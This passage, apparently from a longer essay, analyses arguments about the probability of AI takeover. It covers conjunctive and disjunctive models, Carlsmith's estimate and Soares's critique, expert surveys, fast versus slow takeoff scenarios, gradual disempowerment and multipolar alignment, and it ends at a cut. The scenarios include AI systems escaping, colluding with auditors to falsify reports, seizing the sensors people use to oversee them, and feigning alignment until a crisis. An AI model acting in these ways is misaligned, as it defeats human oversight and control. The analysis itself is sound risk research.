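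*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways to model a catastrophe. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the catastrophe is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The rules for calculating the two are:

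P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A is true)

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) thinks that discussions have concentrated too much on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that this story has too many specific details to be likely, so he looks for alternatives to each part of it. An AI might not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its owners could release it to make money or because they were dying and desperate. It could even stay officially confined, as an adviser that had always been right and that nobody dared to overrule.

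Sotala combined these alternatives into four sample scenarios. The first is the familiar one in which an AI escapes and takes over. In the second, companies and governments hand over functions to AI systems until they depend on those systems. In the third, a company follows its AI adviser's increasingly questionable suggestions until it dominates the world. The fourth is a catastrophe but not a takeover. Several weak AI systems rebel early, despite poor odds, because each expects a stronger rival to appear if it waits, and they do enormous damage before people contain them.

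Sotala's lists of alternatives allow hundreds of combinations, but that alone doesn't make a takeover likely. Dividing a path with a 20% chance into ten versions with a 2% chance each leaves the total at 20%. Additional paths raise the total only if they cover futures that the earlier ones left out. Simply adding the chances together can also overstate the total. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and points out that several could happen in the same future. For example, an AI that had slowly gained a great deal of power might also find a way to become much more powerful quickly.

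If there are five independent paths to takeover, each with a 20% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of takeover is therefore about 67%, even though each path is unlikely on its own.

But paths to takeover are unlikely to be independent. They may all require, for example, that training often produces AI systems with dangerous goals. Suppose this premise has a 40% chance of being true, and each path has a 20% chance of leading to takeover if it is true and no chance otherwise. The chance of takeover is then 40% of 67%, or about 27%.

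Part of this fall comes from making each path less likely, since a 20% chance that depends on a 40% chance is 8% overall. To stay at 20% overall, each path would need a 50% chance if the premise were true, and the total would then be 39%. The total can't exceed 40%, however many paths there are and however likely each one is if the premise is true.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula with this structure:

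p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that people develop transformative AI, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. (The paper uses "takeover" more broadly than usual, to include one by an AI with good goals.) The other two terms are the chances that the takeover turns out badly in one of two ways. Both paths to disaster include p₁ and p₂, so if either is small, the total is small too.

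A shared defence can also link the paths. If people closely monitored every powerful AI system and could quickly shut any of them down, they might stop a takeover whichever path it took. The table shows how different defences would change the example.

| Situation | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Five independent paths, each with a 20% chance | 67% |
| All five also need a premise with a 40% chance | 27% |
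| As above, and people completely block one path | 24% |
| As above with no path blocked, but one defence has a 50% chance of stopping all five | 13% |

In this example, an imperfect defence against all five paths reduces the risk far more than a perfect defence against one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but conclusions about the overall risk also require checking for other routes and shared weaknesses. An obvious weakness of the shared defence in the example is that if it fails, all five paths are open at once.

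### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known attempt to quantify a conjunctive argument. He gave each of his six premises a probability, then multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise, in brief | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, strategic AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
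| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power, with very damaging effects | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is the closest to an estimate of takeover, since the last premise concerns how bad it would be. Carlsmith considered the result a lower bound because AI could take power without all of the premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

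He also warned readers not to rely much on the exact figure. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He worried that most of the people he discussed these issues with were already concerned about them. He thought that detailed pictures of the future generally turn out to be wrong, and even this argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

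Small changes to the probabilities of several premises are enough to produce a revision as large as Carlsmith's, to more than 10%, in May 2022. For instance, raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would bring the product to nearly 12%. Treating the first two premises as almost certain and leaving the other four unchanged would give about 10%.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that Carlsmith's estimate is much too low, partly because of his method. He argues that people who want to seem reasonable avoid very high or very low probabilities. If they give every step about a 50% chance, a three-step argument comes out at 12.5% and a six-step argument at less than 2%, so the answer depends mainly on how many steps the writer chose.

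Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This only weakly confirms his estimate, since he had tried to make the two versions consistent. He also restated the argument in terms of how humanity would avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this didn't help, because Carlsmith still assumed that catastrophe required everything to go wrong.

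Soares suggested breaking survival into steps instead. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, *and* researchers take the problem seriously and handle it well. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival only 22.5%. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that the same cautious habits can produce a low chance of catastrophe or a low chance of survival, depending on which one the writer breaks into steps.

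Soares (2022) later made a longer list of his own in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance of disaster above 90% because so much would have to go right to avoid it. Among other things, a leading AI company would need a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure. The company would also have to stop its technology from leaking.

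This list has the same problem in reverse. Carlsmith replied to the shorter version that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a research community that wasn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. Soares accepted that some items on the longer list could make up for others, and that the items were correlated, because a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. He concluded that the chance of survival was higher than the product of the separate chances. He remained pessimistic because he thought humanity had shown itself generally incompetent, as in its response to COVID-19.

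One commenter noticed that the list also assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. The chess handicaps show why that should be a separate premise.

Treating problems as independent when they tend to occur together makes conjunctive estimates (the chance that all of them occur) too low and disjunctive estimates (the chance that at least one occurs) too high. Imagine that three things could go wrong, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three go wrong is 12.5%, and the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. Now suppose they depend on how competent people are. In a competent world, each has a 10% chance of going wrong, and in an incompetent world, each has a 90% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each problem still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three go wrong rises to about 37%, and the chance that at least one does falls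 to about 64%.

Carlsmith agreed that correlations matter but didn't think writers could structure an argument however they liked. Some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought a good argument has as many steps as its claim needs and makes any shared cause a separate premise. For AI catastrophe, he thought it needed at least two steps and probably three: people build advanced AI, making it safe is difficult, and they fail with fatal results. He also considered raising his fifth probability, since a world where AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to lose control entirely.

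The number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Using his own numbers, Soares got about 69% with Carlsmith's six premises and 77% with the three-premise version. He was much more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous AI would arrive by 2070, that companies would deploy it and that people would fail to learn from early accidents. The choice of structure can raise or lower an estimate, but someone with firm opinions about the individual steps can reach a high or low answer with either structure.

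Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also focus on survival but keep the structure that Soares criticised. They list four things that could save humanity over the next few thousand years: scientific barriers that stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on building such AI, AI goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, and reliable ways to detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one would be enough. If each had a 50% chance of failing after the previous ones had failed, the chance of disaster would be about 6%; if each had a 90% chance, it would be about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each of the four faces serious difficulties, and that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in them to rule out significant risk. If so, people who dismiss the danger should explain which of the four they are counting on, and why it would still work if the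 others failed.

None of these methods has become standard. *P(doom)* is the usual name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes such estimates as subjective judgements with no agreed way to calculate them. Two people with the same P(doom) may therefore have different paths in mind and disagree about how those paths are connected. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* recommends neither a purely conjunctive nor a purely disjunctive model, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone.

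### Which paths did researchers expect?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Seventy-five replied.

| Scenario | Median probability, if a catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|
| One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
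| Several AIs that learned to seek influence in training fail catastrophically | 10–12.5% |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | 10–12.5% |
| AI makes a war between humans catastrophic | 10–12.5% |
| People deliberately misuse AI | 10–12.5% |
| Other scenarios | 20% |

Individual answers varied widely, so this does not show agreement that the five scenarios are about equally likely. Almost two thirds of the respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

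The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. The first had received far more attention than the rest, but about 69% of respondents said they considered it less likely than when they had entered the field. This may only mean that they had come to expect something else to happen first.

The survey can't show that a catastrophe is likely, because it asked people to assume one. Two respondents could give the same answers, including 20% for "other", and still disagree about the overall chance of an unlisted catastrophe. It would be 2% for a respondent who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and 0.2% for one who thought the chance was 1%. The respondents also worked on AI safety or governance, so they may not represent AI researchers in general, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

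*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a survey of AI experts about the overall risk from AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is an informal essay on a question like the 2020 survey's: if the arrival of AGI has gone very badly, which scenarios could have led there?

### Unlisted scenarios

The highest median in the 2020 survey was for scenarios that weren't on the list. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no published account. Nearly all the listed scenarios apart from the first had become prominent only in the previous four years, so a similar survey in 2016 would probably have missed several of them. This is a good reason to think later lists are incomplete too.

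There may also be methods of taking power that people couldn't recognise in advance. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century trying to predict how people in the 21st would cool their houses. They might think of evaporating water, because sweat works that way. If they saw a diagram of an air conditioner, they would probably dismiss it, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. Carlsmith found takeover stories harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. But in his replies to Soares, he acknowledged that things nobody can think of yet were also a source of danger, "plausibly the biggest by far".

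*Probing the Improbable* (2008) provides a way to include this kind of ignorance in an estimate. Suppose that a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is reliable only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's estimate. Someone who finds every known route to takeover nearly impossible should therefore be less confident that takeover won't happen than the calculation suggests.

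The same formula limits very high estimates. Soares acknowledged that however many problems he added to his list, the chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. Things can also go well in ways nobody has listed. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares placed most of his hope in some surprise he hadn't thought of. Not knowing the details is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it doesn't by itself make takeover more likely than not.

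When somebody describes a new path to takeover, the total estimate shouldn't automatically go up. A person who has already set aside some probability for unlisted scenarios can move part of it to the new one. The total should rise only if the new path is more plausible than they expected the missing ones to be, or if it avoids an obstacle they thought applied to all of them. In the earlier example, new paths could raise the total above 40% only if at least one of them didn't need the shared premise. Passive takeover would be such a path for Carlsmith's argument.

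## Does the argument depend on how fast AI improves and where it is used?

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent takeover scenarios and their assumptions. They called a scenario fast if AI abilities jump well ahead of what past progress would predict, and slow otherwise, even if progress is rapid.

| Scenario | Speed | Systems | How humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | An AI becomes superintelligent, gets out and overpowers everyone. |
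| Flash economy (Andrew Critch) | Fast, over several months | Many | AI systems take charge of whole industries, which people soon depend on and can't take back. |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 (Paul Christiano) | Slow | Many | People hand over more and more decisions, with no clear turning point. |
| Another alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Systems trained to make the world look good seize the sensors and records that people use to check on them. |
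| *Production Web* (Critch) | Slow | Many | Automated companies maximise output until nobody can stop them. |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Influence-seeking systems behave well until a crisis, then take control. |
| Soft takeoff (Daniel Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | One AI gets more computing power, pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats them all. |

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, AI systems learn to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. They gradually take over running police forces, companies and factories to meet those measures, and people's real goals have less and less influence. In the second part, training produces systems whose goals are unrelated to the intended ones but easier to achieve with influence. These systems cooperate with people until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster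 sets off a chain of failures that people can't reverse.

In *Production Web*, companies automate until AI systems do business mostly with each other, each trying to produce as much as possible for its own market. Customers and shareholders benefit, so governments hesitate to intervene even when the signs of trouble are obvious. Eventually the machines use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

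### What has to go wrong

Clarke and Martin's main finding was that fast and slow scenarios depend on different failures. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, people make their mistakes early, by building the system and perhaps by releasing it. After that they have no time to respond, so it hardly matters how competent governments are or how fiercely companies compete. But the AI must be extraordinarily capable, because it starts with almost no resources and has to defeat everyone else.

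In most slow scenarios, AI systems already run factories, drones and much of the economy before any conflict begins, so they can win with less capability. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, they don't need to be able to seize power at all, because people keep giving it to them. The difficulty is explaining why companies and governments would keep deploying misaligned systems for years, in some scenarios after repeated accidents. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, since anyone who stops may lose business or military strength to competitors who continue.

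Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" shows how one assumption can substitute for another. In it, an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Engineers fix this and similar problems, which makes everyone more confident, until the systems are too powerful to correct. In the table, one feature of the story changes at a time.

| Change to the story | What takeover would then require |
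|---|---|
| AI abilities jump within days | Few human errors after release, but an AI that can win from a weak position |
| Companies compete less fiercely | More capable AI, or faults that are harder to see, because people would stop sooner |
| The systems' goals are cruder, such as maximising output | Stronger competition, because the damage would show earlier |
| AI runs more of the infrastructure | Less capable AI |
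| Quick fixes never work | Much stronger competition, because accidents would keep getting worse in plain sight |
| Quick fixes always work | Nothing would be enough, because people could correct each fault in time |

The greatest danger may come from fixes that work well on weaker AI systems but fail on stronger ones, because the early successes would lead people to hand over more power. A problem that engineers can never fix may be less dangerous, because it might frighten people into stopping.

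The chance of takeover can still depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI systems have dangerous goals. After a sudden jump, an AI might have a 20% chance of being able to take over from a weak position. If people then have a 90% chance of failing to stop it, the chance of takeover is 18%. With slow progress, AI systems that already run much of the economy might have a 60% chance of being able to take over. If people have only a 10% chance of ignoring years of warnings, the chance of takeover is 6%. But if competition raises that 10% to 40%, the chance of takeover rises to 24%, which is higher than after the sudden jump.

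These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily an overall risk estimate can depend on assumptions about speed and competition. If a sudden jump has a 30% chance, the estimate is about 10% with weak competition and 22% with strong competition.

We can't tell from history how strong the competition would be. Countries have had nuclear weapons since the 1940s without using them in every war where they might have given a temporary advantage. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change. AI would be more like nuclear weapons if a small disaster came first, the harm quickly followed the mistake, and everyone could see beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. It would be more like fossil fuels if the profits came early and the damage came late and fell mainly on other people.

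It is also unclear how much of an advantage an AI would need to take over. Economic reasoning suggests it would need a large share of the world's money, computing power or another important resource. But Hitler controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources in 1920 and did enormous damage 20 years later, with no special advantage in intelligence. If similar methods would work for an AI, the fast scenarios require less ability than they seem to.

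### When would seizing power be worth it?

Speed also affects whether an AI would have good reason to seek power. In a later essay, Carlsmith says some of his earlier work was too vague about this. An AI would compare its best plan for getting power with its best alternative. The choice depends on how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

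Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even then she would have to leave the country and live under another name. She might want the money very much and still prefer to keep her job.

If an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, most of these considerations would matter much less. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to one method, such as lying, it could probably find another. Carlsmith thinks that only a weak form of instrumental convergence is then needed, since the AI only has to prefer having taken over to its best alternative. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if success were guaranteed. The range of methods partly answers this objection, because an AI with similar scruples might find an honest one. But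 it doesn't help with an AI that objects to disempowering people at all, because every method would do that.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. But slightly weaker AI systems would already be in use, some of them helping to secure the company's computers and watch for misbehaviour. The general argument is therefore simplest when progress is very fast, and in slower cases it needs more detail about the systems' goals and what they could do without being caught or stopped.

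### Inside the developer, across the economy, in government

An AI system that works inside its developer may have access to a lot of computing power, the company's code and the training of its successor. It has no factories or weapons, so it would need to escape, persuade people to help, or influence the systems the company releases later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI can fully build its successors, securing and monitoring it will become much more important.

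The company's own staff, and any outsiders it lets in, are best placed to notice trouble. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an outside check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So outside reviewers can disagree with a developer in public. But the review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, which would be a long delay if AI abilities were changing over weeks.

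*Across the economy*, AI systems might control payments, deliveries, hiring and factories. Far more people could notice a problem, including customers, accountants, journalists and regulators. But each would see only a small part of it, and some would rely on AI for their own checks, as in the story about the factory and its auditors. The usual warning signs could also fail if the systems were trained to improve the statistics people were watching. Even if people saw the problem, they might depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

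*Government and military* systems could start with the most direct forms of power, such as surveillance, policing and weapons. Citizens might notice when an AI system treated them unfairly, and courts could hear their complaints. Military systems would have fewer observers, mainly commanders, engineers and officials with access to secret information. Some faults might not show up in peacetime. In one variant that grew out of the 2021 comparison, rival countries hand their defence to AI systems that faithfully serve their operators but misjudge each other and their own chances of winning. Nobody discovers these errors in testing, because they matter only once the systems are facing real opponents and have already committed to fight.

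The speed of AI improvement matters most for a system inside its developer's organization, because it has to turn its intelligence into other kinds of power before people react. A system that already controls weapons or a large part of the economy could do great harm without becoming any more intelligent. A general argument that takeover is possible doesn't need to specify where the AI is used, but estimating how capable the AI would have to be, or how likely people are to catch it in time, requires that detail.

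### When people hand over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create things. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens being prosperous and willing to cooperate.

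The losses could also reinforce each other. As people's share of economic power fell, they would have less political influence, which would make it harder to pass laws protecting their place in the economy. Individuals might see this happening but still use AI, because a company or country that refused would fall behind those that didn't.

This resembles the first part of *What failure looks like*, but that scenario depends on AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals. In gradual disempowerment, each system could do exactly what its user asked. For example, a company's AI might increase profits and a ministry's AI might cut costs, but together they could produce a society that almost nobody wanted.

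Gradual disempowerment is a takeover if AI systems end up making the most important decisions and pursue goals that people would reject. It is harder to call it a takeover if each AI faithfully serves a human owner and competition between the owners causes the damage. It is not a takeover if a few people keep control and use AI to ignore everyone else, though most of humanity might be just as powerless.

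Removing every tendency to seek power from AI systems would prevent most of the seven scenarios in their usual form, but not gradual disempowerment, and using one word for all these cases would hide that difference. Like other forms of passive takeover, gradual disempowerment falls outside Carlsmith's argument, so people who worry about it need a separate argument for why institutions would stop serving people and why nobody could reverse the change.

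### Is takeoff already under way?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that continued, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any speed-up from AI. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

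*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had meanwhile brought forward its forecast for an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table shows the dates by which two of the forecasters thought it had a 50% chance of arriving.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
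|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These dates show when the forecasters expected AI to reach a certain level, not how quickly they expected it to improve afterwards, and the two estimates can change in different directions. In August, the group also added to its model the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

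The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The evidence has serious limitations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

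Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast without extra computing power would take four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

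Better AI could then speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this trend gives superintelligence within a year. But the factor of ten comes from a chain of rough assumptions, and the extrapolation holds only if automation keeps speeding up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human research team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will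 be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Such a large change within three months is a reason to take fast takeoff more seriously, but also to be cautious about the new dates, because the same model had just failed to predict the present and Lifland and colleagues couldn't reach firm conclusions about why. Their simpler methods gave dates for a superhuman researcher ranging from July 2027 to mid-2028.

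Others who follow AI closely have also revised their views. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano, who wrote three of the four slow scenarios with many systems, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks there is a little less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He warns against plans that fail if one arrives then and plans that fail if one doesn't.

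### Limits on a very fast takeoff

Even if AI research speeds up dramatically, discoveries about the physical world may still take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to study this limit. An agent chooses which ideas to test, and its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is:

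β + (1 − β)r

When half of all ideas are useful, a very intelligent agent with β = 0.9 finds useful ones only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent with β = 0.1, because guessing works well. When a tenth are useful, it is 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times, the ratio between the two levels of intelligence.

The time each test takes also matters. In the simulation, a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Adding steps that required authorisation cut the very intelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission made up a larger share of its total time.

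This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI invents advanced physical technology within days. But in the simulation, intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests. A smarter agent can't design a faster test or learn more from the same result, so the limit is partly due to how the model defines intelligence. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out competitive races, knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier discoveries. Progress in the model can also be much faster in digital settings, where most AI research happens.

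A fast takeoff in software could therefore be followed by much slower growth in AI's power over the physical world. This slower growth would make it harder for a system with no resources to take over, but it would be less of an obstacle to systems that people had already put in charge of laboratories, factories or weapons.

### Which parts of the argument survive?

The evidence from 2026 makes very fast AI progress more plausible but doesn't show that it will happen, so the general argument is most useful if it doesn't depend on speed. The table compares what the argument would require in three cases.

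| Part of the argument | Sudden jump inside a developer | Slow spread of misaligned AI through the economy | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of the work that gives people power | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| People fail to keep control or win it back | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI systems have unintended goals | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| AI systems seek power | Needed | Needed in some versions | Not needed |
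| AI can defeat people from a weak starting position | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Competition keeps people deploying AI despite warnings | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

Only the claims about AI's abilities and people's failure to keep control apply in every case, and they aren't enough to show that a takeover is likely. People could give AI most of the world's work and still keep control if the systems had acceptable goals and if institutions continued to serve human interests.

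More of the argument holds if gradual disempowerment is set aside. Unintended goals remain a danger whether AI improves suddenly or slowly, and wherever people use it. Carlsmith thinks the default path to superintelligence leads to what he calls *global vulnerability*, in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. This could happen with one AI or many, even if none of them is certain of winning.

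How much warning people would get, how much competition would matter, and how capable AI would need to be all depend on how fast AI improves and where it is used. If AI improves suddenly, someone who expects takeover has to explain how a system with few resources could defeat everyone else. If it improves slowly, they have to explain why people would keep giving power to systems that had already caused harm.

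## Does the argument depend on how many AI systems there are?

Many people who doubt that AI will take over expect rival companies and countries to own many AI systems, which will keep each other in check. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend a version of this view, tentatively concluding that a future shaped by many superintelligent systems would be safer than a future shaped by one. Some of the systems might share human values and defend people's interests. Even if most didn't, people might still have influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do in international politics.

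Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that having many systems would also create a separate danger, because a long conflict between AIs could kill human bystanders. Other writers are more worried, because the systems might all have the same flaw, cooperate against people, or do harm through competition that nobody controls, as in *Production Web*. *Safety's Second Way*, which responds to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, argues that safety researchers still think mainly about a single rogue AI and neglect the risks from groups of AIs.

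### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of being safe. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will share those values.

This reasoning works only if the systems' chances of being aligned are independent. If ten independent systems each have a 10% chance, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. But ten copies of one model will probably be all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance of having at least one aligned system is still about 10%. The average number of aligned systems is one in both cases, but with copies the actual number is usually zero and occasionally ten.

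Whether 65% is really better than 10% depends on how many aligned systems it would take to protect people.

| Aligned systems needed | Chance with ten independent systems | Chance with ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If one or two aligned systems are enough, independent systems are much safer. If it takes three or more, copies are safer.

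If there were ten AI systems, one aligned system might be enough to prevent a takeover if people still controlled the data centres and armies, because it could warn them in time to shut the others down. But people would have to believe the warning, and the nine misaligned systems might also claim to be aligned and accuse the aligned one of lying. In an open conflict, one system in ten would probably be too weak to protect anyone, especially if its rivals had been less scrupulous about gathering resources. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus, people might need all ten to be aligned.

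Independence also becomes less attractive as developers get better at alignment. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, ten copies of one system have a 90% chance of all being aligned, but ten independent systems have only a 35% chance. Independence makes it less likely that every system is misaligned, but more likely that at least one is.

### What counts as one system?

In *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra imagines one company, Magma, that trains one model, Alex, and later deploys many copies of it. If the copies work together, they form a single group.

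Suppose instead that three developers run a million copies of five models, and that all the copies cooperate as one group. The table shows how the 10% example changes if someone treats each developer, model, copy or group as an independent chance.

| Unit | Number | Chance that at least one is aligned | What the number helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 27% | How many organisations could notice a problem or stop deployment |
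| Models | 5 | 41% | How many separate attempts at alignment there have been |
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | How much work the AI systems can do |
| Groups that act together | 1 | 10% | Whether any AI would oppose the others |

The figure for copies is clearly wrong, because running a model a million times doesn't give its developer a million chances to align it. The figure for models may be too high as well. Training a model costs far more than running it, so many organisations will use someone else's, and those that train their own will probably imitate methods that have already worked. If those methods have a hidden flaw, all five models could share it. But companies also adapt models to different jobs, which could make even closely related systems behave differently.

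These counts are easy to confuse. Someone who argues that no AI could dominate the world because there will be millions of them is counting copies, but the conclusion follows only if there are many groups with different aims.

### Shared flaws

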